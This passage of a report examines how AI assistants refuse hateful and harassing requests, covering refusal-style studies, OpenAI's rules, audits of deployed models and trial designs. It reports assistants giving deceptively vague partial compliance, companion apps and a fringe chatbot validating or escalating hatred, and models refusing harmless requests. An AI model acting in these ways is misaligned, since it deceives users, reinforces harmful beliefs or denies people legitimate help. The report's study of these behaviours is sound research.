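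The best argument for satisfaction as a goal is that an assistant can't influence users who have left, which is also ThroughLine's argument for keeping people talking. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, note that refusals can affect which models people choose. If a curt refusal sends the user in request A to a model that will write the post, the refusal has protected nobody and ended any chance of changing the user's mind. The argument is stronger for request C, where the assistant could present evidence over a longer conversation.

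But keeping users is useful only if it leads to something good. In Kireyev's logs, most users who stayed used their next message to press for what the model had refused. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep users, so they might overstate the benefit. Kireyev warns that a company could use the same method to increase engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests.

### The honesty of partial compliance

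Partial compliance was the most popular refusal, but this may be partly because it deceived participants. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make these answers vague and not to say it was refusing anything, which they describe as creating "an illusion of compliance". Participants rated partial compliance about 4.4 out of 7 for transparency, slightly above the rating of about 4.3 for a refusal with reasons, even though the vague answers hid what the chatbot would not do and why, which the refusal with reasons stated openly. Some participants may have found the vague answers transparent because they didn't notice that anything was missing.

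People often answer a spiteful question with a few harmless generalities to avoid a confrontation, and Zheng and colleagues point to research that treats this as politeness. Friends can usually recognise the evasion from a tone of voice or a change of subject, but an assistant's user has only the text and may believe that the generalities are the best answer the system can give.

The content moderator in request D shows why that matters. Suppose the assistant suspects malice and pretends to cooperate, but supplies weak examples of hate speech. The moderator's filter catches all of them, so the moderator concludes that the filter works, and real abuse gets through. A plain refusal would have been annoying, but the moderator would have known to look for test material elsewhere.

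An assistant could give the same general information and add one sentence about what it has left out. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, but Pasch's data suggest that users can tolerate some openness about limits. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task beat ordinary answers in 27% of comparisons, while ethical refusals did so in 4%. However, many of those answers may have done better because they gave users everything they wanted, not because they were open about limits.

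Hiding the refusal would achieve little for requests A and B anyway. A user who asks for a post mocking an ethnic group will notice if the result contains no mockery, and will probably feel tricked as well as refused.

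## Audits of deployed assistants and the rules their makers publish

The rating experiments used refusals that researchers had written or ordered in advance, so they don't show how assistants on the market usually answer hateful requests. Evidence of that comes from the instructions some companies publish for their models to follow and from *audits*, in which outside researchers send a system many prompts and classify its answers. Audits involve no real users, so they can't show what people do after reading an answer.

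### OpenAI's rules on hate and abuse

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a set of instructions for the company's models, with sample answers labelled as compliant or as violations. In the version of 27 October 2025, every rule has a level of authority. Neither users nor companies that build products on the models can override a *root* rule, but users can change a *user-level* rule with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the rules on hate or abuse.

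The ban on hateful content is a root rule. It covers slurs, insults and dehumanising language about people's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or similar traits. Request A, for a post that mocks an ethnic group, clearly falls under it.

The rule against abusing individuals is much weaker. It is a user-level default, so a model may insult someone if the user explicitly asks and the answer breaks no other rule. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and refusing him counts as a violation. That seems right, because he is the only target. But the default's wording doesn't distinguish his request from that of a teenager who wants to humiliate somebody else. Taken literally, it would allow both. Unless the message in request B attacks the classmate's identity, the ban on hateful content doesn't apply, and some other rule would have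 to prevent the harm.

The sample closest to request B does involve identity. A user enjoys taunting a schoolmate for being gay and has run out of ideas. The model answer declines to write taunts about someone's identity and offers to suggest playful ways to get laughs without putting anyone down. The offer assumes the user wants laughs, which is a sensible guess and fits the view of bullying behind KiVa. But the answer never mentions how the schoolmate might feel. Because it objects only to taunts about identity, it also invites a second request, for taunts about his clothes.

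In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When credible risks arise, the model should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. The announcement lists things to refuse, including dangerous activities and violent roleplay, but it does not list bullying. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, the main problem in request C.

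OpenAI also tries to discourage lecturing. If a user seems vulnerable to radicalisation, the model should calm the situation and present the ideology as harmful and discredited, but in a "non-moralizing, non-lecturing manner". In the sample conversation, a user is thinking of joining the Islamic State (ISIS) because it is said to defend traditions. The model's answer lists governments and bodies that class ISIS as a terrorist organisation, mentions its abuses and the legal risks, and suggests talking to someone the user trusts.

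That answer doesn't scold, but it reads much like a warning of consequences and ignores the one reason the user gave. Asking which traditions the user has in mind would be closer to the approach that looked most promising in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's private messages.

### From refusals to safe completions

In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in its rules to "safe completion", which it expected to make answers more helpful and more transparent. A model trained to refuse judges whether the prompt is acceptable, then answers or declines. Safe completion instead judges whether the *answer* is safe, so the model should give whatever help it can without supplying the harmful part. For example, Yuan and colleagues trained models to give general, non-operational guidance.

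The *Model Spec* includes a sample request for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS. The sample answer declines in two sentences, then outlines how such pamphlets tend to work, the warning signs that someone is being recruited, and how families and teachers can respond. A parent or teacher could use this, but a recruiter could perhaps use some of it too, since the outline mentions promising a sense of belonging and pushing for quick action. OpenAI evidently considers such general information harmless enough to share.

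Safe completion works best when the model can remove the harmful part and leave something useful. Another user wants a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. The recommended answer provides the advertisement without the exclusion and explains the omission. This is more honest than the vague answers that Zheng and colleagues tested. If the user wants to exclude parents instead, the model should just write the advertisement. For request A, a safe completion would only redirect the user.

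These rules describe what OpenAI intends, and the company acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow them.

### How 16 models refuse

Li and colleagues audited 16 models from six developers, giving each 200 prompts that a safety classifier had labelled as unsafe. About two-thirds of the prompts came from a benchmark for testing refusals and the rest from real conversations. The researchers checked GPT-5.5's classifications against 100 answers they had coded by hand, then used it to classify the 3,200 results.

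The models complied fully with 17% of the prompts and partly with 4%. Providers' filters blocked another 2% before the model could answer, and nearly all the rest were refusals. Of the refusals, 70% were on ethical grounds, 23% came without a reason, 6% were based on the company's rules and 1% on a claimed inability to help. Chatbot Arena users liked ethical refusals less than any other kind of refusal.

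The next table shows seven of the models. Its first column of figures covers only hateful prompts, and the others cover refusals of every kind of prompt.

| Model | Hateful prompts refused | Gave an ethical reason | Called the request wrong | Supplied an alternative | Showed empathy towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 8% | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 87% | 61% | 39% | 7% |
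| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 92% | 82% | 44% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 75% | 91% | 67% | 35% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70% | 77% | 78% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 21% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 75% | 72% | 45% | 20% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the smallest share of hateful prompts and Llama 3.1 8B the largest. But only 24 prompts were hateful, so each one changes a model's refusal rate by about four percentage points, and the gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 is not meaningful. On average, the models refused hateful prompts about as often as unsafe prompts in general, but less often than prompts about violent crime, 95% of which they refused. None of the 14 categories covered bullying or harassment of an individual, so the audit provides little evidence on request B.

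Nearly all refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o were stock apologies that gave no reason. The later GPT-5.3 rarely apologised, usually gave an ethical reason and far more often did something useful instead. Apologies also fell in Anthropic's models, from more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 to almost none two years later.

Li and colleagues worry that such refusals put the model in a position of moral superiority. That is possible, but their figures don't separate moral lectures from short explanations. They count a refusal as calling the request wrong if it describes the request as harmful, which OpenAI's own sample refusal of the ISIS pamphlet does in a few words. General moral statements, such as "everyone deserves to be treated with respect", are a better sign of preaching. They appeared in only 1% of refusals by GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, but in 19% of those by Qwen3-32B.

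Across all 16 models, 39% of refusals supplied an alternative, 55% offered to provide one, and some did both. The 39% figure is among the less certain ones, because GPT-5.5 agreed with the human coders on this point in only 83% of the test cases. It also doesn't measure the quality of the alternatives.

Empathy towards the user appeared in 8% of refusals of hateful prompts, compared with 23% of refusals of prompts about sexual crimes. A higher figure would not necessarily be better, because some of the "empathy" consisted of telling users who had asked for something violent that they might need a mental health professional, which could easily sound like an insult. The classification has no category for appeals to empathy for the target, so the audit does not measure how often assistants make them.

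### Ten assistants in longer conversations

Li and colleagues sent each prompt on its own, but people who want their prejudices confirmed may keep talking. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) examined conversations of ten exchanges. They carried out the audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue with a grant from the British government's AI Security Institute.

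The audit covered six general-purpose assistants, three "companion" apps that simulate a friend or partner, and Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network that far-right extremists have used. Two analysts played users who expressed antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. They played each subject in three phases, as a curious or aggrieved person, a committed believer, and a believer who wanted to act. Each system gave 180 answers across 18 conversations, for a total of 1,800 answers.

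The analysts then sorted the answers into types:

| Type of answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Challenged the user and gave detailed guidance or sources of help | 36.8% |
| Validated the user's view uncritically | 19.4% |
| Offered counterarguments or several perspectives without taking a side | 13.5% |
| Challenged the user without detailed guidance | 13.3% |
| Encouraged or escalated the hatred | 9.1% |
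| Avoided the subject | 6.1% |
| Declined to continue | 1.9% |

They also scored each answer for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical). A score of 4 or more counts as "higher-risk" in the next table.

| System | Kind | Average risk | Higher-risk answers out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
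| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| Llama, through Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Arya | General, fringe | 4.2 | 162 |

Arya was the outlier. It encouraged or escalated the hatred in three-quarters of its answers, often with conspiracy theories that the analyst hadn't mentioned, although it argued against violence. It has been available in Apple's and Google's app stores since February 2026. Anyone ChatGPT refuses can therefore install a chatbot that will readily agree with them, so displacement is a practical concern for request C.

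The nine mainstream systems gave 54 higher-risk answers out of 1,620, or one in 30. The rate varied widely between systems. ChatGPT and Claude gave no such answers, while the rate was one in 13 for Gemini 3 and one in eight for Nomi. Uncritical validation was much more common than outright encouragement, making up 24% of Gemini's answers and 49% of Nomi's, but no more than about 7% of those from ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok.

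This kind of agreement matters for request C because, as Costello and colleagues found, an AI's arguments can strengthen a false belief. The mainstream systems challenged the user most often on antisemitism, in 61% of their answers, compared with 56% on migrants and 49% on misogyny, where they more often set out several points of view without choosing one.

An assistant can acknowledge a user's feelings without endorsing the hatred. ChatGPT acknowledged feelings in 43% of its answers, more than any other general-purpose system, and gave no higher-risk answers. Mixed messages are a greater problem. Forty of the answers that challenged the user and offered guidance also validated part of what the user had said, so a user who already held those views could take away only the part they agreed with.

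Companions scored worse than general-purpose systems, averaging 2.0 against 1.5. Dukić and colleagues attribute this to a design that puts the relationship first. That may be true, but part of the gap may also come from the characters they chose. They set up the companions to be "edgy", "judgement-free" and loyal, among other traits, and gave no such personality to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Why the risk rose during conversations

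Excluding Arya, the average risk score rose from 1.6 in the first answer to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations Nomi went from rejecting extremist ideas to adopting them. Replika's score rose by 0.8 and DeepSeek's by 0.5, while Grok's and Claude's barely changed.

Dukić and colleagues suggest that early caution has less influence as a conversation grows, or that training to please users gradually overrides it. The audit's design could also explain the rise. Only the first two prompts in each conversation were fixed. After that, the analysts worked from a flexible script and pressed harder when an answer seemed to validate hatred, so a system that slipped early faced tougher prompts later. Real users may press too, so the rise is worth worrying about, but it doesn't prove that longer conversations alone weaken safeguards.

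The systems were also no more careful with believers who wanted to act than with people who were merely curious. Average risk was 1.8 in the first phase, 1.6 in the second and 1.7 in the third. When a mainstream system declined to continue, its next answer was uncritical validation in 38% of cases. The systems declined only 34 times in all, but the pattern fits what Kireyev found when users tried again.

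Claude was the only system that Dukić and colleagues credited with consistently calming conversations. In one exchange, it pointed out where the user's ideas seemed to be leading, suggested constructive activities and discussed how to raise the subject with people the user trusted. The scores can't confirm this judgement, because Claude's started so close to 1, the lowest possible score, that they could hardly fall. The judgement depends on the analysts' reading of the conversations, and nobody knows whether a real extremist would have calmed down.

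The comparison between types of answer has a similar weakness. Dukić and colleagues report that challenging the user with detailed guidance had the lowest average risk score (1.2), followed by a challenge without guidance (1.4), declining to continue (1.6) and avoiding the subject (1.9). But their scale reserves a score of 1 largely for answers that reject the harmful idea or discourage harm, so a direct challenge was almost bound to score well. In the Alexa experiment, which did measure what users said next, changing the subject worked well.

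Changing the subject can fail. When an analyst suggested to Replika that Jews who were silent about the war in Gaza were complicit in crimes, it thanked the analyst for a pair of jeans. A person who wanted an answer would learn only that the system couldn't handle the question.

Some of these results may already be out of date. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by February 2026 and GPT-5.1 by March, according to its release notes. The differences between developers will probably last longer than the exact figures, but they can also change quickly, as the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 shows.

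Dukić and colleagues want companies to test longer conversations and to disclose the hidden instructions that shape their systems' behavior. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers services that carry content from one user to another, so many standalone chatbots fall outside it, though the government is considering including them. For now, companies largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to check that their models follow the rules they publish.

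### When assistants refuse too much

A strict assistant, on the other hand, may turn away the content moderator and the novelist in request D, who both have a good reason to ask for hateful text.

Under OpenAI's rules, how the model should answer a moderator depends on who supplies the hateful text. If the moderator pastes in hateful posts and asks for a translation, summary or classification, the model should help. The added risk is small because the user already has the material, and OpenAI lists content moderation as a legitimate use. If the moderator asks for new hateful lines to test a filter, the model should refuse, because OpenAI makes no exception for good causes, even for research that seems legitimate. Under these rules, a model could have sorted the hateful examples that staff wrote for the CONAN dataset, but it should have refused to write more.

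A rule that ignores a user's stated purpose is unfair to honest moderators. It is understandable, though, because the model can't check who is telling the truth, and users can't get around such a rule by lying about their jobs.

Quotation falls between the two cases. One user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI's sample answer quotes a short antisemitic line from the 1930s, identifies it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. Giving the same quotation without criticism counts as a violation. The sample answer would meet a teacher's needs but not those of a moderator who needs 500 varied examples.

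The rules are less clear about novelists. The rule on hateful content allows critical, analytical and educational contexts but doesn't mention fiction, while the rule on erotica and gore allows artistic contexts. A bigoted character's lines normally appear without commentary, and adding some would spoil the scene. The novel as a whole arguably provides the critical context, but a model given only a request for six lines of dialogue can't verify that.

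Under OpenAI's rule on illegal activities, if the purpose of a request is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer, the model should assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about intent, such as what the lines are for, to decide whether to refuse. Such a question may offend honest users, and dishonest ones can lie. The model could instead ask about the scene, such as who is speaking and how the others react. This would avoid sounding like an interrogation, and the answer would help the model write better dialogue.

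The same caution can also suppress ordinary opinions, which is the main free speech concern. The examples Li and colleagues use to illustrate their categories include refusals by older models. Llama 2 declined to draft a tweet in favour of legal abortion, Claude 3 Haiku declined to write an email encouraging atheism because it might count as propaganda, and Vicuna declined to write an insult that the user said was for a book. Li and colleagues also cite Cui and colleagues, who found that models with safety training often refuse harmless requests, and Pattison and colleagues, who found that models may refuse to help people get around a rule even if it is unjust or absurd.

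OpenAI's published principles address this kind of concern. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the Model Spec, commits the company to "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. The October 2025 version puts this into practice by classing some refusals as violations. For example, a model should not refuse to write a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people is harmful. OpenAI also prefers defaults that users can change, to avoid being paternalistic. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a public framework that people outside the company can understand and help to shape.

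Neither audit can show whether the models meet this standard, because both tested for overly permissive answers. Li and colleagues kept only prompts that their classifier had flagged as unsafe and removed harmless ones, such as requests to make an offensive text more respectful. Llama 3.1 8B refused more hateful prompts than any other model tested, mostly with a stock phrase, and it might have refused the harmless ones just as often.

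Dukić and colleagues had no category for needlessly heavy-handed answers. In the phase where the user was only curious or aggrieved, 45% of the mainstream systems' answers challenged the user and added detailed guidance. Such answers averaged 441 words across the whole audit, which treats them as the safest kind. A student who had asked an awkward question about immigration might find such an answer a needless lecture. A company that trained its models only to do well on tests like these would have no reason to avoid lecturing the student or to help the novelist.

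## How to measure whether an assistant's answer reduces harm

An assistant could earn perfect risk scores in an audit like Dukić and colleagues' without preventing any humiliating messages. To find out whether an answer prevents harm, researchers need to compare the harm that follows it with the harm that would have followed a different answer to the same request.

Nobody can observe both for the same request, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference across many users who make similar requests.

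Researchers also have to decide what counts as harm. For request B, the simplest choice is the number of humiliating messages that reach classmates. This counts a mild insult in a private message the same as a cruel one in a group chat, so a serious study would also need to measure severity.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 users ask an assistant for a humiliating message, and 30% of people who have a finished text send it. If the assistant complies, 3,000 messages go out. If it refuses, suppose 60% of the users still get the text by asking another assistant or writing it themselves. Those 6,000 users send 1,800 messages. If the assistant refuses but offers to help with the quarrel, and this lowers the share of those 6,000 who send the text to 25%, the total falls to 1,500.

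In general:

messages sent = requests × share of users who end up with a text × share of those users who send it

| Scenario | Users who end up with a text | Share who send it | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Bare refusal | 6,000 | 30% | 1,800 |
| Refusal with redirection | 6,000 | 25% | 1,500 |
| Redirection that drives more users elsewhere | 8,000 | 25% | 2,000 |
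| Bare refusal, if everyone who would have sent a message persists | 6,000 | 50% | 3,000 |

Redirection leads to fewer messages than a bare refusal only if fewer than 72% of users get the text elsewhere. At 72%, 7,200 users would have the text and 25% of them would send it, which gives the same 1,800 messages as a bare refusal. If the offer of help strikes users as a lecture and 80% go elsewhere, redirection leads to more messages than a bare refusal, even though each user who gets the text is less likely to send it.

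The figure of 1,800 in the last row assumes that users who go elsewhere are no more determined than those who give up, which is probably wrong. Only 3,000 of the 10,000 would have sent a message after compliance. If all 3,000 are among the 6,000 who persist, the refusals have prevented no messages. A company that found a displacement rate of 60% therefore couldn't conclude that its refusals had prevented 40% of the harm without also knowing how many of the users who gave up would have sent a message.

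The studies of banned forums can't supply these figures, so researchers would have to find out what refused users do.

### Possible measures

It is hard to find out whether a message reached a classmate, so researchers often measure something easier. This table lists measures roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What researchers would record for request B |
|---|---|
| Rated quality | Whether judges think the answer would dissuade the teenager |
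| Simulated users | How an AI playing the teenager responds |
| Next turn | Whether the real teenager drops the request, argues or rewords it |
| Intention | Whether the teenager still plans to send a message |
| Text sent | Whether the teenager sends one |
| Effect on the target | Whether the classmate receives it, and how it affects him |

### Ratings by people

In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit comments. They varied what a Llama 2 model knew about the conversation and the comment's author, and what extra data they trained it on. Each version answered the same 128 comments, for a total of 4,608 replies. They scored all the replies automatically, largely by counting shared words, and then chose seven versions for people to rate. One group of 2,444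 crowdworkers saw only the comment and the reply, while another group of 2,353 also saw the context.

The automatic scores predicted the crowdworkers' ratings poorly. The rank correlations that Cima and colleagues report imply that the two groups of crowdworkers ordered 17 of the 21 possible pairs of versions the same way, but that the automatic ranking agreed with the second group on only six. Seven versions are too few for a precise correlation, and the researchers had picked six of the seven for their especially high or low automatic scores. Even so, in one version that scored well automatically, 91% of the replies did nothing to challenge the author's behavior. They read like ordinary Reddit comments, and some were toxic themselves.

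The crowdworkers preferred the model without extra training when it could also see the preceding messages, with or without the comment author's history. This suggests that some context helps, but it doesn't show how the people who wrote the comments would react. The crowdworkers were guessing whether a reply would persuade somebody else, and they agreed very little with one another. They also seem to have favored replies that sounded like a moderator, which an angry commenter might resent. Cima and colleagues also distinguish perceived from actual persuasion, and point to the backfire that Bär and colleagues reported.

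According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), campaign professionals did no better than laypeople at predicting the effects of 172 political messages. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. But when the researchers tested how four messages affected people's intentions, none consistently did better than a standard public health message.

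Ratings can correlate with real changes without showing which message works better. People usually defend ratings by citing that correlation. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But suppose that kind-hearted teenagers rate every refusal highly and are also the most likely to drop their plans. Ratings would then correlate with outcomes across teenagers, yet the refusal with the higher average rating could still prevent fewer harassing messages.

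In *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*, Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) tried to make judgements of effectiveness more systematic. They collected 4,214 replies to hate speech and scored each for clarity, evidence, emotional appeal, rebuttal, fairness and how well it suited its audience. Three annotators, all PhD students, tested and refined the guidelines, and one of them then labelled the full set. The researchers trained a classifier to reproduce the labels, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. When they trained it on replies by experts and tested it on replies by Twitter users, the score dropped to 0.66.

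The classifier predicts how an annotator would label a reply. Damo and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether high-scoring replies change beliefs or reduce hateful posts. The 2020 Twitter experiment gives some reason for doubt. Its short empathy appeals offered no supporting facts and rebutted no argument, so they would get low marks for both evidence and rebuttal, yet they led more people to delete their tweets.

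### AI judges

A company could instead ask a language model to judge its assistant's answers, which is quick and spares people from reading hate. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) compared 12 open models with experts who had scored replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. They measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

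The models' best agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.19 when they scored one reply at a time and 0.25 when they chose the better of two. It rose to 0.35 when the researchers inferred the choice from the separate scores. Two of the models agreed with each other far more closely (0.76) on which reply was more coherent, but neither had a kappa above 0.21 with the experts on that task. So when several AI judges agree, they may be making the same mistake.

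These results may understate what current models can do, because Alali and colleagues tested older open models and excluded closed ones. The experts also rated about 95% of the replies 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, which left few clear differences for a model to detect.

Even perfect agreement with experts would show only that an AI judge can replace the experts. To show that it can predict harm, researchers would have to compare its scores with what users did. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) made a similar comparison, checking an AI judge against real debates in which people had marked the replies that changed their view. The judge's scores separated these replies well from the others. For request B, researchers could give the judge pairs of answers from finished trials and ask which had led to fewer messages. The judge shouldn't have seen the results during training, and picking the right answer only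 half the time would be no better than chance.

The test should include each type of answer, because a judge may favour some types over others. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also used debates in which people had confirmed that a reply changed their view. Compared with those people, models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. A judge with the same bias would overrate corrections and underrate appeals to empathy.

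### Simulated users

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the person talking to the assistant. Researchers could use one to test any answer, including compliance, without a real classmate getting hurt. But the results would apply to real teenagers only if the simulated teenager reacted to a refusal as a real one does.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated users' replies in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulated user, based on a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in either case.

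The simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time when another model judged the assistant's position correct and 49% when it judged the position incorrect. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken claim about black holes. The real user repeated the claim, but the simulator corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A simulator playing the user in request C would probably give in too easily to a correction, because the claim that Jews control the banks is false and the simulator tends to favor the correct position.

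Other simulators in Huang's study changed their behavior more realistically between challenges and endorsements, but two based on Claude models pushed back far more often than people did. Evidence from other studies is also mixed. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can effectively and cheaply replace people in multi-turn tests of assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and lacking in realistic frustration. This lack of frustration matters more for request B than for ordinary tasks, because frustration is one of the main reactions researchers would want to study. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), the best simulator passed both the task and naturalness tests in 46% of conversations.

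A language model that simulates people's answers realistically may still misestimate how a message changes them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used data from an experiment on climate change with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted each person's answers almost as accurately as simple statistical models did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the realism of the answers had almost no relation to the accuracy of the estimated effects (a correlation of 0.10).

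The errors were largest for actions. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with how much they did in a task that planted trees. In one model's simulations, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the instructions. A simulated teenager who admits that a message would be cruel is therefore probably more likely than a real one to give up the plan to send it. Li and Ji used small, older models, so newer ones may do better. They recommend checking simulated effects against real experiments, and otherwise using simulations only to choose which ideas to test on people.

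Random assignment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison when a model plays the user. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that changing the treatment can also change the person the model simulates. For example, a model playing a teenager in a quarrel might play a gentler teenager after a sympathetic refusal. Researchers can check for this by asking the model about something the refusal couldn't have affected, such as the teenager's age or how the quarrel began. If the answers differ between groups, the comparison is no longer fair.

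When a language model simulates users, it also helps to start from what real users think. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated belief changes matched people's only when the model began with realistic initial views. Adding demographic and personality traits made no significant difference.

Companies should also be wary of relying on a single automated persuasion score. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, and seven models came first on at least one. The average rank correlation between the reliable tests was 0.25. Part of the disagreement came from counting a refusal as a failure to persuade. A model that refuses to manipulate someone may therefore get a low score, even though it might be able to talk a teenager out of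 sending a harassing message.

### What real users do next

Conversation logs show how real people react, at little cost and without asking them extra questions. They help identify answers that provoke arguments or repeated attempts. A company could also count how many users get the hateful or harassing text from its assistant within a day of being refused, which would reveal refusals that fail when users ask again.

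But Huang's data show that a user's next turn can easily mislead. The assistant didn't challenge users at random, so those it challenged may have differed from those it endorsed. Users also left more often after a challenge, so the figures for those who replied omit some of the people who most disliked being challenged. As in Kireyev's logs, silence doesn't show whether a user has given up or gone elsewhere.

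Asking people what they intend to do comes closer to measuring behavior. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. This suggests that researchers can use intentions to tell which of two answers works better, even if intentions exaggerate how well it works. The finding is compatible with the weak link between belief and action in Li and Ji's data, because one message can change both beliefs and actions more than another without changing both in the same people.

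Whether the teenager sends the message is a better measure still, but a standalone assistant can't detect this. One built into a messaging app could, though it would miss a message sent through another app or an insult spoken at school. Researchers have to ask about anything the assistant can't detect.

The effect on the classmate matters most, but researchers rarely measure it. Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of counterspeech and found that most involved people affected by hate little or not at all, and that 26 relied on the researchers or other academics to label or evaluate replies. They also held focus groups with organisations that deal with online abuse of women. Two of them described abusers who know their target personally and try to isolate her by spreading lies or private images. One such image could do more damage than dozens of insults, and counting messages would not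 show that difference.

### A trial for request B

No AI company appears to have published a randomised trial of how different answers to harassing requests affect what users do next. Twitter's test of prompts to reconsider shows that a company can run such an experiment on a huge scale, and Kireyev's study shows that researchers can learn a lot from logs. A trial for request B could combine a large experiment with log analysis.

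Software would identify requests for help humiliating a particular person. It would have to do this before the assistant answered, so that the answer couldn't influence who entered the trial. The trial would exclude users who mentioned violence or self-harm, and they would get the company's normal safety response.

Chance would then assign each user, not each request, to one of four answers:

- a bare refusal
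- a refusal with a one-sentence reason
- the same refusal and reason, plus an empathy appeal
- the same refusal and reason, plus an offer to help the user tell the classmate what he did wrong

None of the four answers includes the humiliating text. The last two each add one element to the second, so the researchers could tell which addition made a difference. Each user would get the same type of answer on every attempt. If the type were picked at random each time, a persistent teenager might see all four, and the researchers couldn't tell which had worked.

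The researchers would use the logs to check whether users reworded the request or accepted the offer. A week later, they would ask users in a short survey whether they had sent a humiliating message to or about the person, and whether they had got the text elsewhere. They would preregister the first survey question as their main outcome. However, an empathy appeal might make users ashamed to admit what they did, which would look like a fall in bullying. Some users might agree to share the messages they sent, so the researchers could partly check the survey answers.

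Dropout could also make a refusal seem to reduce harm when it doesn't. Suppose two groups have 1,000 users each, and 100 in each group send a message. In the first group, everyone answers the survey. In the second, the refusal annoys 50 of the 100 senders so much that they leave without answering. The survey would then find that 10% of respondents in the first group sent a message but only 5.3% in the second, even though the refusal prevented nothing. Researchers should therefore report how many people are missing from each group and check whether the result would hold if many of them had sent a message.

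### How many users the trial would need

The required number depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. This table assumes a 5% significance threshold and 80% *power*, meaning the trial has an 80% chance of producing a significant result if the difference really is that large.

| Difference between two groups | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 SD on a scale, such as strength of intention | About 390 |
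| 0.1 SD on a scale | About 1,570 |
| A fall from 10% to 9% in the share who send a message | About 13,500 |

For outcomes measured on a scale, the number of people needed is roughly 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% takes a much larger trial because it is a small change in something most users don't do.

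Comparing three answers with a bare refusal takes three tests, and each could produce a false result by chance. A strict correction for this would raise the number of users needed in each group from 13,500 to about 18,000. If only 30% of users answered the survey, the company would have to enrol 60,000 in each group, or 240,000 in all. Twitter's trial was nearly as large, so a large company could run a trial of this size, but most university researchers could not.

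Some users would enter the trial by mistake, such as a novelist or someone writing a roast a friend had requested. If they made up one-fifth of each group and never sent a harmful message, a fall from 10% to 9% among the others would become a fall from 8% to 7.2% overall. The trial would then need about 17,200 users in each group, before the other adjustments.

An answer that prevents a few cruel messages might also insult thousands of people who meant no harm. To measure this, reviewers who don't know which answer each user received could identify the harmless requests. Researchers could then compare how often the users who made them felt accused or failed to get legitimate help with each answer.

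### Consent, privacy and minors

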